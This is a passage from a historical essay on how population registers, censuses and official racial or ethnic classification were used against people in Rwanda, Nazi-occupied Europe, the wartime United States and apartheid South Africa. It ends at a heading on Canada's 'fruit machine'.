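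Rwanda's king, Mutara Rudahigwa, and his council tried in the 1950s to remove the three labels from official documents. In a 1957 note, the king argued that the entries often had no real basis and that newspapers were using them to create factions. He wanted to record occupations instead. He also had an interest in playing down the difference, since the chiefs under him were mostly Tutsi. The *Bahutu Manifesto*, written by Hutu intellectuals that year, argued for keeping the labels, at least for the time being, because without them nobody could prove with statistics that Tutsi had a monopoly of education and power. Part of the Belgian administration also wanted the entries for its surveys, and the labels stayed on official documents.

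In November 1959 Hutu crowds began burning Tutsi houses, and some used papers to choose which ones to burn. A missionary saw two armed men demand the tax booklet of a family whose house they meant to burn. The booklet listed the owner as Tutsi, but someone had crossed out both "Tutsi" and "Hutu" several times, and bystanders argued that the booklet was unclear. The missionary later heard that the house was still standing.

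Hutu leaders governed Rwanda after independence in 1962. A 1964 law required people to hold identity cards, and from 1981 everyone over 16 had to carry one. On the card, *ubwoko* now meant ethnic group rather than clan. Each commune also kept a population register and a census sheet on every person. Anyone moving permanently to another commune had to report to both mayors and exchange their old card for a new one. Anyone staying in another commune for more than three days had to register and get a permit.

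These records supported quotas. Under a policy called *iringaniza*, or balance, each group was to receive places in secondary schools and public jobs in proportion to its supposed share of the population. Each child's school file recorded their ethnicity and moved with the child from class to class. A 1986 ministry report found that Tutsi had exceeded their quota of secondary places in almost every year, and proposed cutting their share to compensate. The population figures used to set the quota were doubtful. When the recorded share of Tutsi fell from 11.05 per cent in 1979 to 10.94 per cent in 1980, the interior ministry suspected that Tutsi were falsifying their papers or marrying into Hutu families. The quotas gave Tutsi a strong reason to change their papers, and some did, though nobody knows how many.

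Officials responded by investigating ancestry. In one case, they looked into a director at the industry ministry whose family had become Hutu on paper around 1950 because it owned no large livestock. The interior minister ruled in 1985 that the man could remain Hutu. In 1987, apparently at the request of the president's office, the local prefect received orders to seize the papers of all descendants of the director's grandfather and issue new ones identifying them as Tutsi. Two years later the interior ministry issued general rules. Hutu who had opportunistically registered as Tutsi around 1950 had to remain Tutsi, and impoverished Tutsi who had become Hutu at that time could remain Hutu. Tutsi who had become Hutu since the 1959 revolution had to change back.

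### The promise of November 1990

In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mainly Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. On 13 November President Juvénal Habyarimana announced a new identity card without the ethnic entry. He presented it chiefly as a security measure, saying the enemy had taken advantage of the old card. A few weeks later he assured his party that the change would not abolish the ethnic groups. *Kangura*, an extremist newspaper, campaigned against the new card. It argued that only Tutsi who wanted to hide could object to the ethnic entry, and claimed that most Tutsi had already passed themselves off as Hutu. The government had not distributed the new cards by April 1994.

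Meanwhile, local officials enforced the old ones. Jovithe Ryaka, a Tutsi from the eastern commune of Kabarondo, lost his papers after the war began. A clerk who played football with him wrote "Hutu" on the replacement card and told him it would be useful one day. The mayor, Octavien Ngenzi, noticed, fined the clerk 500 francs and made out another card that said "Tutsi". In 2018 Ryaka told this story to a Paris court, which upheld Ngenzi's life sentence for his part in the genocide.

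### Cards at the roadblocks

Habyarimana was assassinated on 6 April 1994. Over the next three months, soldiers, gendarmes, militias and civilians killed between 800,000 and a million people, most of them Tutsi. At a church in Gikondo, in the capital, Kigali, gendarmes took people's identity cards and compared them with a list of names before militiamen came in with machetes and clubs. Two forensic doctors who visited months later found papers on the altar that had burnt edges and all belonged to Tutsi.

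Killers set up roadblocks on tarred roads and dirt paths, often only a few hundred metres apart. State officials tried to control who guarded the roadblocks and which papers people had to show. In May Tharcisse Renzaho, the prefect of Kigali, listed the required documents on national radio, including identity cards, travel passes and residence permits. He later added that civil servants with official travel orders need not show the other documents, since they would have needed them to get the orders.

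An identity card could decide whether someone lived. Killers took one woman to the edge of a pit four times but let her go after seeing the Hutu card she had obtained in 1979. A hotel worker in Butare survived by altering the crossings-out on his card. He thought this had worked only because nobody in the town knew him, and that people in his home commune would have exposed him. Survivors' accounts probably make false cards look more reliable than they were, because people whose cards didn't protect them were less likely to survive.

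Claudette's genuine identity card identified her as Hutu, and she had attended secondary school and met little discrimination. The political scientist Timothy Longman recorded her story in 2001, and Piton retells it. In April 1994 a rumour spread that her family was not really Hutu. A delegation went to her father's home region to check and learned that people there had known her grandfather as a Tutsi before he moved away. Vervust quotes his answer when his granddaughter asked why he had become Hutu. He said he had been neither rich nor powerful, "so why should I be called Tutsi?" Killers murdered the grandfather on the hill where he lived. Neighbours caught and killed Claudette's father after he fled. A soldier kept her younger sister alive as a sexual slave and later took her with him to Zaire. Catholic nuns hid Claudette for two months, until the RPF arrived.

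Piton's main finding is that the killers both relied on the cards and distrusted them. As early as 15 April, officials in the north said that checking cards was not enough because the enemy had stolen some. Others rejected any card issued after 6 April. Some communes had written "RP" on cards for "registre de la population", and roadblock guards apparently mistook this for a sign of the RPF and killed some of the holders.

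Killers judged people by appearance when they doubted an identity card. A presenter on the extremist radio station RTLM told listeners in June that they could recognise a Tutsi by height and face, and that looking at the nose was enough. This put Hutu in danger too. Another broadcast warned that people at the roadblocks were accusing Hutu with small noses or light skin of being Tutsi, and told the accusers to check with a local councillor or the mayor. Local knowledge was more reliable than appearance. When an interviewer asked in June about taking ethnicity off the cards, Renzaho replied that this would achieve nothing because officials could check the population registers and neighbours already knew each other's group.

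He could draw on a registry and a local administration, so his remark does not show that the cards were unnecessary. The people who settled doubtful cases were often the officials who had issued the cards. In 1999 the Rwandan justice ministry named 89 mayors among the suspected organisers and most zealous killers, including 78 of the 139 in office when the genocide began.

### The six questions

| Question | India | Rwanda |
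|---|---|---|
| Who defined the category? | Provincial governments notified communities, at first with central approval. | Belgian officials printed the options; people chose among them, but chiefs could overrule them. After independence communes recorded the group, and ministries sometimes changed it. |
| Did records name and locate people? | Yes, through registers, roll calls and passes. | Yes, through booklets and later cards, alongside census and population records. |
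| Who could obtain them? | The police and the provincial officials who ran the policy. | Local officials, ministries and the intelligence services. In 1994, anyone guarding a roadblock could demand a card. |
| What legal consequences followed? | Restricted movement, heavier sentences and, for some, confinement and the loss of their children. | Preference for some Tutsi under Belgian rule, then quotas that limited Tutsi. No law prescribed the killing, but the state organised it. |
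| Could people appeal or leave? | They could petition, but not challenge the notice in court. | Many changed group, openly or by fraud, but officials could reverse the change. |
| What emergency lifted the limits? | None. | The war from October 1990 and the president's assassination. |

British officials described the Indian law as exceptional legislation, although it lasted 81 years. Brown thinks this description still set some limit, because it marked the policy as a departure from normal law. Independent India's committee wanted to make similar powers part of ordinary law, without arguing that any emergency required them.

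In Rwanda the wartime emergency was decisive. The state had recorded people's ethnicity for decades, and officials used the records to discriminate throughout the 1980s, but Piton notes that there were no pogroms from the mid-1970s to the end of the 1980s. The mass killing began after the war had turned Tutsi civilians into suspected enemies, and under a government prepared to organise it. The government the RPF formed afterwards issued new identity cards that did not list ethnicity.

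## Censuses and population registers in the Second World War

Most of the statistical systems in Europe and the United States before the Second World War had more ordinary purposes, such as economic planning and cutting municipal paperwork, than Rwanda's in the 1980s, where officials recorded ethnicity largely because they meant to act on it. Pressure to turn the earlier systems against minorities came from officials in other countries as well as from Nazi Germany. Seltzer and Anderson connect six cases with the Holocaust, and they attribute the misuse of population data entirely to the Nazis in only two, Germany and Poland. In the Netherlands, France and Norway, senior local officials adapted the existing systems or proposed new ones.

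### The German censuses of 1933 and 1939

Germany held a census on 16 June 1933, four and a half months after Hitler came to power. It collected each person's religion and place of birth. Achim Gercke, a Nazi genealogist, had wanted the place of birth for the study of "population-biological questions".

Dehomag, the German subsidiary of the American company IBM, supplied Hollerith machines to process census answers. A clerk read each form and punched holes in a card, with each hole's position representing a particular answer. A photograph in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* shows women at the German census office in 1933 beneath a board with instructions to use number 3 for Jews. One machine then sorted the cards by category, and another computed the results. According to the museum, officials used the same type of equipment for the 1939 census. They could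 find out how many Jews lived in a given city much faster than by counting the forms by hand.

The 1933 figures no longer matched the law after the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which classified people by their grandparents. Someone who had been a Protestant from birth could now count legally as a Jew, and a census question about the person's own religion would miss them. On 12 July 1937 the Gestapo, the secret police, met the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, to discuss a register of Jews that they had been planning since 1935. Adolf Eichmann, who later organised the deportations, attended. They asked for the next census to include an extra card recording the religion of each person's four grandparents, as the proxy for "race". They postponed their own register until after the census to avoid doing the work twice.

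The census took place on 17 May 1939, a year late because of the annexation of Austria. Every household had to fill in a supplementary card with its members' names, dates of birth, ancestry and higher education. According to Zimmermann's *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung*, a history of the cards written for the German Federal Archives, the government tried to get honest answers by threatening heavy penalties for false statements, promising to use the answers only for statistics, and having people return the card in a sealed envelope.

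Within Germany's borders before the annexation, statisticians counted 233,646 people with at least three Jewish grandparents, 52,005 with two and 32,669 with one. Nearly 20,000 people in the first group did not belong to the Jewish religion. A list of synagogue members would have missed them, along with most of those who had one or two Jewish grandparents. The authorities would have found these people the hardest to identify from other sources. Church records could help them trace converts, but only parish by parish.

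### Where the deportation lists came from

Historians disagree about whether the police used the cards to find people. Götz Aly argued that officials immediately copied the answers about grandparents into the police registers of residents. Saul Friedländer wrote that local police marked the census cards of Jews with a "J" and that the SD received copies of the local census lists. Jutta Wietog, who wrote her dissertation on the Nazi censuses, rejected both accounts and suggested that the two historians may have confused the census with the *Volkskartei*, a separate population card index set up soon afterwards. In her account, the statistical office worked on the cards until March 1941 and until then answered only enquiries about individual cases, which still broke the promise of secrecy on a small scale.

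The dates partly support Wietog. Jah, in *Deportations in the Nazi Era*, records that police deported about 17,000 Jews of Polish background in October 1938, before the census. In October 1940 the authorities removed more than 6,500 Jews from Baden and the Palatinate, in the south-west, while the statisticians still had the cards. So the police could find people without the cards. But the cards reached the police registration offices in April and May 1941, and systematic deportations from Germany began that October. Zimmermann thinks it rather unlikely that the cards helped to prepare the deportations, and nobody has proved that they did. Still, a Gestapo office would have had about five months to check its lists against the census.

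The cards then went to the Reich Genealogical Office, which dealt with proofs of ancestry. Most survived the war in a building the state had confiscated from Berlin's Jewish community, which afterwards used them to answer enquiries about individuals. The cards list about 277,500 people of Jewish descent, often with the last address each person had chosen freely.

The Gestapo compiled most of the lists of people deported from the Reich that are now held in the Arolsen Archives, a German collection of records on Nazi persecution. One list includes Helga Drexler, who was 17 when a Gestapo officer came to her Berlin flat on 24 September 1942. He took her and her father to a synagogue, and two days later they were on a train to Estonia. The officer needed a name and a current address to make such an arrest. A census taken more than three years earlier was a poor source for the address, especially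 since many people had been forced to move.

The police had several better sources. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum lists the membership records of Jewish communities, tax records, parish records and police registries of Jews. The authorities also made Jews identify themselves. In the autumn of 1939, they made the Jewish community in Vienna register its members' names, addresses and dates of birth. From September 1941, Jews in Germany over the age of six had to wear a yellow star. Elsewhere in Europe, neighbours often showed the police where Jews lived.

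Black writes in *IBM and the Holocaust* that with IBM's technology "Hitler was able to automate his persecution of the Jews". He credits it with organising nearly everything, from identifying Jews in censuses and registrations to deporting and enslaving them. The museum disagrees, pointing out that about 4.5 million of the 6 million murdered Jews lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, where the Germans would not have had machines of this kind even for census tables. Many of those Jews lived in mostly Jewish communities that were easy to find.

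The museum's argument is convincing for eastern Europe, but the machines did exist in Germany and the West. The evidence there connects them with totals rather than with lists of names. Totals were useful for planning a policy across the continent. The minutes of the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where officials discussed the details of the mass murder, list more than 11 million Jews in 31 countries and regions. In the same year the SS installed Hollerith machines at the headquarters of its concentration camps to keep track of living prisoners and their skills, so if one camp needed tailors, the SS could find out which other camps had them. IBM's technology therefore helped the regime exploit prisoners, which is a serious charge but a different one from helping it find people in their homes.

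### The Netherlands: a register for everyone

The statisticians who built the Dutch register were proud of it. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Central Bureau of Statistics, told American colleagues that the new system would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify the work of town halls and help social researchers. J. L. Lentz, his successor as head of the population registration office, had published a book, *De Bevolkingsboekhouding* ("population bookkeeping"), which an American sociology journal reviewed in 1937.

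The register that the occupiers took over in May 1940 tracked people when they moved and already recorded their religion, so Lentz had most of the details he needed for his special registers of Jews and Gypsies. The occupiers also required Jews to come forward, as they did in other countries. Officials could use the general register to check who had not come forward and where to look for them. Without it, they would have had to piece together the same information from synagogue lists, tax files and informers, and they probably could not have covered the whole country so quickly.

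The authorities began deporting Jews from the Netherlands to the death camps in July 1942. They deported more than 100,000, a higher share of the Jewish population than in any other occupied country in western Europe. They also sent Dutch Sinti and Roma to Auschwitz. Seltzer and Anderson conclude that the registers and the identity cards based on them played an important part in the arrests. They cite the German official in charge of administration and justice in the Netherlands, who stressed in September 1941 that registration was critical. But he wrote this ten months before the main deportations began, so his remark is better evidence of what the occupiers expected from the register than of what it achieved.

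Seltzer and Anderson's comparison of two groups within the Netherlands is more informative. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, although they had fewer local connections to help them hide. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees had avoided registration and most Dutch Jews had not. But the refugees had already fled the Nazis once and may have been quicker to distrust an official letter or go into hiding, so the comparison probably overstates the register's effect. It still suggests that people missing from the register had a better chance of surviving.

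Lentz, one of the six officials whose motives Seltzer and Anderson compared, was a highly respected expert in population registration. The office already had everyone's details, so the special registers were a small technical step, and he took it quickly.

### Carmille in France and Jahn in Norway

René Carmille, a senior army comptroller, took charge of the Vichy government's new statistical service in November 1940. He planned to replace occasional censuses with a permanent punched-card file on every citizen, and gave each person a 13-digit number to identify their file. The number recorded sex, year and month of birth, birthplace and order in the birth register. Its first digit also showed legal status. Under a scheme from November 1941, French citizens had a 1 or a 2, depending on their sex, while Jews among the "indigenous" subjects of the colonies had a 5 or a 6. The first digit therefore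 did not distinguish Jewish citizens from other French citizens of the same sex.

The Interior Ministry wanted a compulsory identity card for French citizens and asked Carmille's service to help. A law of 30 May 1941 made people report every change of address, and in 1942 the service collected the new addresses of about 4.4 million people, roughly 11 per cent of the population. The ministry had not wanted to run this system alone because of the workload, so the statisticians supplied information the police could not easily have obtained otherwise. Three historians who examined the service's record judged the 1941 law one of the most effective instruments of Vichy's repression.

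After the war, many people remembered Carmille as a patriot, with good reason. He secretly prepared to mobilise an army of 300,000 against the Germans, and he hid his index of demobilised soldiers among civilian files. The plan collapsed when the Germans occupied the southern zone in November 1942. He wrote that his service excluded "any police role". Some of his staff passed the design of the identity card to the French government in London and to Allied intelligence, and apparently helped to forge it. The Gestapo arrested Carmille early in 1944, and he died at Dachau.

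The service also delayed the identity card, but after some early mistakes most of the delay came from conscientious work, so it is weaker evidence of sabotage than it may seem. Regional offices were supposed to issue each number within 20 days but often took several months. One office gave two different numbers to the wife of Marshal Pétain, the head of state. The Toulouse office alone reported 6,820 forms with errors, and the statisticians corrected what they could. In Marseille in 1943, the regional manager rejected thousands of forms from people who said they were French. He had the city set up an office to examine them, although he admitted that checking nationality was not his job.

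Another of Carmille's managers wanted to help the police watch people without a permanent home. In January 1942 he proposed a definition of the "floating population" loose enough for officials to include anyone they thought they should control. The Interior Ministry rejected the proposal because it would have been difficult to put into practice and because booklets issued under the 1912 law already served the same purpose for nomads and fairground traders.

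Seltzer and Anderson count Carmille among the officials whose proposals put vulnerable people at greater risk. His defenders point to his work on a secret army to fight the Germans. These judgements are compatible. He could not call up soldiers without knowing where they lived, and the police wanted those addresses too, so his work against the Germans also built much of what Vichy asked for.

His files probably contributed little to the arrest of Jews. The first identity cards came out in 1943, a year after trains began carrying Jews from France to Auschwitz. But from August that year, Jewish citizens in and around Paris were among the first to receive the card, embossed with the word "Juif", so anyone who checked their papers could see how the state had classified them.

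In Norway, Gunnar Jahn, the head of the national statistical office, also proposed a major new data collection under the occupation, for both statistical and administrative use. Seltzer and Anderson include him because the proposal would have put vulnerable people at greater risk, but they do not connect it with any arrest. The Germans deported a relatively small number of Jews from Norway. Because there is only a proposal to examine, most of the six questions have no answer here, and there is no basis for saying that Jahn's plan gave the police anything they lacked.

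### The United States: counts by block

On 9 December 1941, two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau published the first of several reports on people of Japanese ancestry. It took the figures from answers to the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it gave the military authorities on the West Coast counts for census tracts, which are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people. It also supplied the block maps described earlier.

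Calvert Dedrick, the expert the bureau had sent to San Francisco, helped the Army use this material. On 16 March the agency in charge of the removal issued bulletins for Arizona, California, Oregon and Washington. They listed the numbers of Japanese residents and heads of Japanese families in each small administrative district. Five days later Dedrick sent the colonel organising the removal a memorandum on the Japanese population of Bainbridge Island, near Seattle, which the Army was about to clear.

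All of this was mesodata, which pointed the authorities to particular blocks. It did not identify anyone, as Kenneth Prewitt, who later ran the Census Bureau, explained in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*.

For an operation against everyone of Japanese ancestry, such counts were nearly as useful as names. The Army posted orders district by district, instructing a member of each family to report. It needed to know where to draw the boundaries and how many people to expect, and the number of family heads showed how many registrations its staff would have to handle. Sending soldiers to count households along the whole coast would have taken time and warned people what was coming. The census gave the Army a nearly complete count, less than two years old, from information people had provided for other purposes.

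Before Congress changed the law, the bureau's director, J. C. Capt, offered to let the defence authorities check confidential information on individual Japanese Americans. He and Dedrick also campaigned, without success, for a national population register for military and statistical use. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), Seltzer and Anderson found that the bureau helped lobby for the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which let other agencies use its records for the war.

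### The names from Washington

For decades the bureau maintained that it had never handed over individual records. An official statement quoted in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* (Okamura, 1981) acknowledged the wartime change in the law but said there was no evidence that anyone had released identifiable information because of it. When Prewitt apologised in 2000 for the neighbourhood data, he still believed the names had stayed secret. Seltzer and Anderson themselves wrote in 2001 that no definitive evidence contradicted the bureau.

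They found that evidence a few years later and presented it in March 2007. The bureau had kept no record of any disclosure, so they searched the files of the Commerce Department, which handled other agencies' requests for census data. According to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, they discovered that Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau had asked on 4 August 1943 for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, DC, area. The bureau supplied them within seven days, in memos with Capt's initials. Prewitt called the evidence convincing.

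The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, said it made the request to protect the president. In March 1942, a Japanese American man on a train to the Manzanar camp in California had told another passenger that they should have the "guts" to kill President Roosevelt. By the time of the request 17 months later, the man had been hospitalized with schizophrenia. It is hard to see why his remark called for a list of people on the other side of the country.

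The documents prove one release for one metropolitan area. It took place more than a year after the Army had begun removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast, so it cannot explain how officials carried out the removal. Seltzer suspected there had been other releases, because officials who replied within a week had probably done the same thing before. That suspicion is reasonable, but the speed of one reply can't prove it. The researchers found five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI, and none concerned Japanese Americans. In 2007 they were still trying to find out whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

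### The six questions

| Question | Germany | Netherlands | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the category? | The Nuremberg Laws, through the grandparents' religion. | The occupiers; Lentz's office applied it to the register. | Vichy and the occupiers defined who was Jewish. Carmille's office coded legal status. | The census recorded race, and the government chose whom to remove. |
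| Did records name and locate people? | Yes, on the supplementary cards and in local registers. | Yes, and the register followed people when they moved. | Yes, with changes of address from 1942. | Not in the tables and maps used on the West Coast; yes in the list for Washington. |
| Who could obtain them? | Statisticians had the cards until spring 1941, then police registration offices and the Genealogical Office. | The registration office, the police and the occupiers. | The statistical service, the prefectures and the Interior Ministry. | The Army had the block maps; the Secret Service had the Washington list. |
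| What legal consequences followed? | Exclusion from public posts, a compulsory badge and deportation. | Special registration, marked papers and deportation. | For Jews, marked papers and deportation. | Removal and internment on the West Coast. |
| Could people appeal or leave? | Conversion did not help. A few could dispute their ancestry. | Some refugees stayed off the register. | Some people used forged cards. | No. American citizenship gave no exemption. |
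| What emergency lifted the limits? | The war, though the regime had removed most limits before it. | Invasion and occupation. | Defeat and occupation. | The attack on Pearl Harbor. |

The American list and the German cards had very different legal positions. Congress had suspended census secrecy before Morgenthau made his request, so the bureau broke no law by answering it. German households had returned their cards in envelopes printed with a statement that only the statistical office could open them, but two years later the cards were in the police registration offices.

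## How officials judged race, ancestry and sexuality when records did not settle it

A register helps officials identify people by a trait only if it records that trait. In Nazi Germany, apartheid South Africa and Cold War Canada, officials also had to classify people whose papers were missing or disputed, or who had never told the state about the trait. They examined bodies, questioned relatives and neighbours, and in Canada photographed the pupils of people's eyes. These methods are the closest historical precedents for using software to infer hidden traits.

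### Ancestry proofs in Nazi Germany

The Nazis described Jews as a race but had no physical test for belonging to it, so the Nuremberg Laws relied on the grandparents' religion. Under a decree of November 1935, anyone with three or four Jewish grandparents was legally a Jew. Someone with two was also a Jew if they belonged to a Jewish congregation or had a Jewish spouse, and otherwise usually counted as a *Mischling*, a person of mixed descent. A grandparent who had belonged to a Jewish congregation automatically counted as Jewish by race. A Christian woman who had converted to Judaism when she married was therefore treated as racially Jewish when officials classified her grandchildren.

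Most Germans had to prove their descent themselves. For the basic proof, they collected birth or baptismal certificates for themselves, their parents and their four grandparents, and marriage certificates for their parents and grandparents. Civil registration had covered the whole country only since 1876, so people often had to write to parish priests for earlier records. The SS required its members to trace their ancestors back to 1800, and its officers to 1750.

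In *The Nazi Ancestral Proof* (2007), the historian Eric Ehrenreich traces the public's acceptance of the proofs to ideas about eugenics and race that genealogists had spread before the Nazis took power, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Ehrenreich '90 Book, The Nazi Ancestral Proof, Released*. Almost everyone behaved as if the requirement to prove their ancestry were legitimate, according to an abstract of his research at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Companies used genealogy in their marketing, and "Professional Kinship Researcher" became a prominent occupation.

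The Reich Genealogical Office decided doubtful cases, many of which concerned paternity. A man whose legal father was Jewish might claim that his mother had conceived him with someone else, and if the office believed him, he would have two fewer Jewish grandparents. The office could ask a university institute for an anthropological opinion. The anthropologist compared the man with his mother and both possible fathers in features such as the eyes, hair, nose, ears and fingerprints, and used photographs if one of the possible fathers had died or emigrated.

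Blood groups provided the soundest evidence in these examinations. A man with group O cannot normally father a child with group AB, so a blood test could sometimes rule out a possible father. It could not show that anybody was Jewish. Assessing resemblance depended far more on the anthropologist's judgement, and he might also look for features he considered typically Jewish. The decree of 1935 had avoided judging race by appearance, but the experts reintroduced the practice for the cases where papers were least useful. Once deportations began, the result of an examination could decide whether a person lived. If the examination proved nothing, the legal father's religion still counted.

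### Ritter's assessments of Roma and Sinti

Officials could not identify Roma and Sinti by religion, because most were Christians. From 1936 the psychiatrist Robert Ritter ran a research unit at the Reich Health Office in Berlin that assessed them individually. His staff visited camps and homes, often with police support, and asked people about their relatives. They checked the answers against parish registers and police files and drew up large family trees. They also measured heads, recorded eye colour and took photographs, fingerprints and blood samples.

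Ritter's unit then classified each person as a "Gypsy", as one of several grades of "mixed" descent, or as a non-Gypsy. It relied more on the family trees than on the measurements, which never produced a reliable physical marker. But a family tree could only show that someone descended from people whom earlier priests or policemen had called Gypsies, and Ritter's staff presented those old judgements as findings about heredity.

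Ritter believed that about nine in ten of the people he studied were of mixed descent, and that the mixing had made them antisocial and criminal. This was the reverse of the rules for Jews, which gave some protection to people with fewer Jewish grandparents. In December 1938 Heinrich Himmler ordered the police to register all Roma and Sinti, and made the Reich Criminal Police Office responsible for deciding, based on an expert opinion, who belonged to the group.

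Ritter's unit had written nearly 24,000 assessments by the end of 1944. After Himmler's deportation order of December 1942, the police used them to choose whom to send to Auschwitz. The instructions exempted some people, including those the unit had assessed as "pure" Sinti, but local police often ignored the exemptions. About 23,000 Roma and Sinti from several countries entered the "Gypsy camp" at Auschwitz, and most died.

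The assessments therefore helped to send people to their deaths, but the police could also deport people without them. In May 1940 they deported about 2,500 Roma and Sinti from western Germany to occupied Poland, before Ritter's staff had written most of the assessments. According to Hubert, the Nazis murdered more than 300,000 Roma and Sinti. On that figure, the great majority of the victims were never assessed.

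### The Population Registration Act in South Africa

South African laws had long treated people differently by race but defined the races inconsistently. The same man could be classed as "Coloured", a label mainly for people of mixed descent, when he looked for work and as "native" when he married. The Population Registration Act of 1950 gave everyone a single classification for all purposes. That classification determined where people could live, which schools and jobs were open to them, whom they could marry and whether they could vote.

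The South African History Archive's *Divide and Rule* reprints South Africa's racial definitions. A white person was someone who "in appearance obviously is, or who is generally accepted as" white, unless they were generally accepted as Coloured. A native was someone who was "in fact", or was generally accepted as, a member of an African "race or tribe". Everyone else was Coloured. The Director of Census could change a person's classification at any time after giving them a hearing, and anyone could object to another person's classification.

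Some members of parliament wanted a definition based on "blood". The interior minister preferred what he called "the judgement of society", according to *What's in a name?*, the sociologist Deborah Posel's study of how the system worked. Officials who had administered racial laws for decades agreed with him. They thought trying to establish everyone's race precisely would waste time and money.

The government began with the 1951 census and gave much of the work to party supporters, who were typically unemployed and had little education. Census-takers recorded their judgment of each person's race and sent it to the director with a photograph. Posel found that this first judgment was usually final. In 1953 the director extended the power to classify to all officials of the Department of Native Affairs, and teams of them went to workplaces, stations and residential areas to continue classifying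 people.

### Pencils, ear lobes and football

The Act let classifiers decide what counted as evidence. In the pencil test, an official put a pencil in a person's hair and told them to bend down. If the pencil stayed in, the official judged the hair too woolly for the higher category. Posel says the test separated white people from everyone else, but Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, quote a woman who knew it as a way to separate Coloured people from Africans. Officials apparently used it for whichever racial boundary they were enforcing.

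Other officials had their own preferred tests. Some felt people's ear lobes, which they believed were softer in Africans, and one magistrate relied on the skin on the inside of the arm. Another official was certain he could recognise a Coloured man by the way the man spat. Some classifiers examined people's genitals, though they spared anyone they considered obviously white.

"General acceptance" covered almost everything else about a person's life, and officials asked about schools, neighbours, friends, jobs and churches. The *Cape Times* reported that in Johannesburg a man was considered a native if he played soccer or had a low bed, and Coloured if he played rugby or had a high bed. Willie Vickerman had attended Coloured schools, lived in Coloured areas and worked in Coloured jobs. But an official classified him as a native because his wife was one and because he came from Bechuanaland,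 now Botswana, where the official supposed only natives lived.

Old records could also mislead officials. A railway machinist in Cape Town, who had always lived as white, learned in 1952 that his birth certificate said "mixed". According to SAHA's *An appalling "science"*, he had to choose between resigning and taking a lower grade reserved for non-Europeans. He resigned, his wife divorced him, and his sister didn't tell him when their mother died. Bowker and Star explain that registry clerks had sometimes written "mixed" when one parent was, say, a Swedish immigrant and the other a white Afrikaans speaker. An official who took the word to mean mixed race could reclassify the person.

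### Why a vague definition suited the classifiers

Posel argues that the people who designed apartheid knew that race was a social judgement and said so in parliament. They believed that races existed, but considered race too obvious to need a scientific definition. She disagrees with the many accounts that present apartheid as an attempt at a science of race, or suggest that its leaders hid their belief in such a science after the Nazis had discredited it.

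Officials who relied on common sense were very hard to contradict because they only had to convince themselves. If the law had specified a nasal index or a fraction of ancestry, a person could have disputed the measurement. The method was also circular, since apartheid kept Coloured people in certain jobs and districts, and officials then treated having such a job or address as evidence of being Coloured. Posel argues in *Race as Common Sense*, first published in 2001, that treating race as a construct directly increased the classifiers' power.

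Her evidence from the debates and individual cases is strong. However, nobody kept a central record of how classifiers reached their decisions, so how common any one test was cannot be known. Most people never contested their classification. Some agreed with it, while others could not or would not appeal.

### Informers and appeal boards

Officials could count friendships as evidence, so neighbours could report them. In the 1960s anyone could pay 20 rand to object to another person's classification and set off an investigation. In Durban in 1960, two investigators pushed their way into the home of a postman, Johannes Botha, and questioned his wife, his neighbours and his four-year-old son. A Coloured man had visited on two Sundays, and the neighbours had decided he must be a relative, when in fact Botha had been thinking of buying the man's car.

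A person who disagreed with a classification had thirty days to object. Special boards heard the cases in private, without the ordinary rules of court, and the average wait was fourteen months. Attending a Coloured school in the meantime created evidence that a child was Coloured, so one girl in Cape Town studied by correspondence for eight years. Her elder sister postponed her marriage to a white man. The family had agreed to kill themselves if they lost. They won after a stranger read about them in a newspaper and lent them 500 rand for the appeal.

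Winning a classification case could also be dangerous. In 1967 the boxer Ronnie van der Walt, who had attended a white school and fought on the white circuit, received a letter classifying him as Coloured. If he proved that he was white, investigators would probably discover his wife's Coloured ancestry, and he could face prosecution for living with her. He moved the family to Britain before the board heard his case.

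Some people's official race changed several times. Officials first classified Vic Wilkinson, a Cape Town jazz musician, as white and then as Coloured, and reclassified him twice more as he remarried and moved house. At fifty he crossed the colour line for the fifth time, when officials classified him and his Asian wife as Coloured so that the family could live together.

In the 1968 figures that Bowker and Star reproduce, all 91 people who moved from Coloured to white had asked for the change, as had all 136 who moved from African to Coloured. Of the 38 who moved down, from white to Coloured or from Coloured to African, only four had asked. The state or an informer presumably started most of the other 34 cases.

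### How the courts responded

Erasmus's *Negotiating racial boundaries* examines 38 published Supreme Court rulings from 1956 to 1974 on which group a person belonged to. The individual won 28 of them. These cases don't show how often objections succeeded in general, because the law reports mostly contain cases that set a precedent and few people could afford to appeal that far.

The judges found appearance and descent almost unusable as tests. One asked whether two-thirds, three-quarters or seven-eighths "Bantu blood" made someone a native. Another pointed out that the children of one couple could look white, African or mixed. The judges therefore favoured general acceptance, but applied it less harshly than the board. The board wanted applicants to meet all nine of its conditions for being white, which included living among white people, speaking like them and "rejecting and forsaking"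 relatives who were not white. The judges looked at a person's life as a whole and would not treat failing one condition as proof that someone was not white. In 1967 a court struck down the definitions of the Coloured subgroups as "void for vagueness", because a person could belong to more than one.

These rulings complicate Posel's argument. A vague definition gave power to whoever made the final decision, and when that was a judge, the vagueness could help the person appealing. The government responded by changing the law, and Parliament amended the Act at least ten times, often retrospectively. A 1962 amendment barred anyone who freely admitted to Coloured or African descent from being classified as white, unless the admission proved false. A 1969 amendment required people to prove their own classification beyond reasonable doubt, the standard prosecutors must meet in a criminal trial.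 It also stopped the boards from considering hearsay about ancestry, although people often knew only what their mother had told them about their father.

Individuals won 21 of the 24 published cases from the 1950s and 1960s, and seven of 14 in the 1970s. The numbers are small, but one would expect a fall after the burden of proof moved.

### Canada's "fruit machine"

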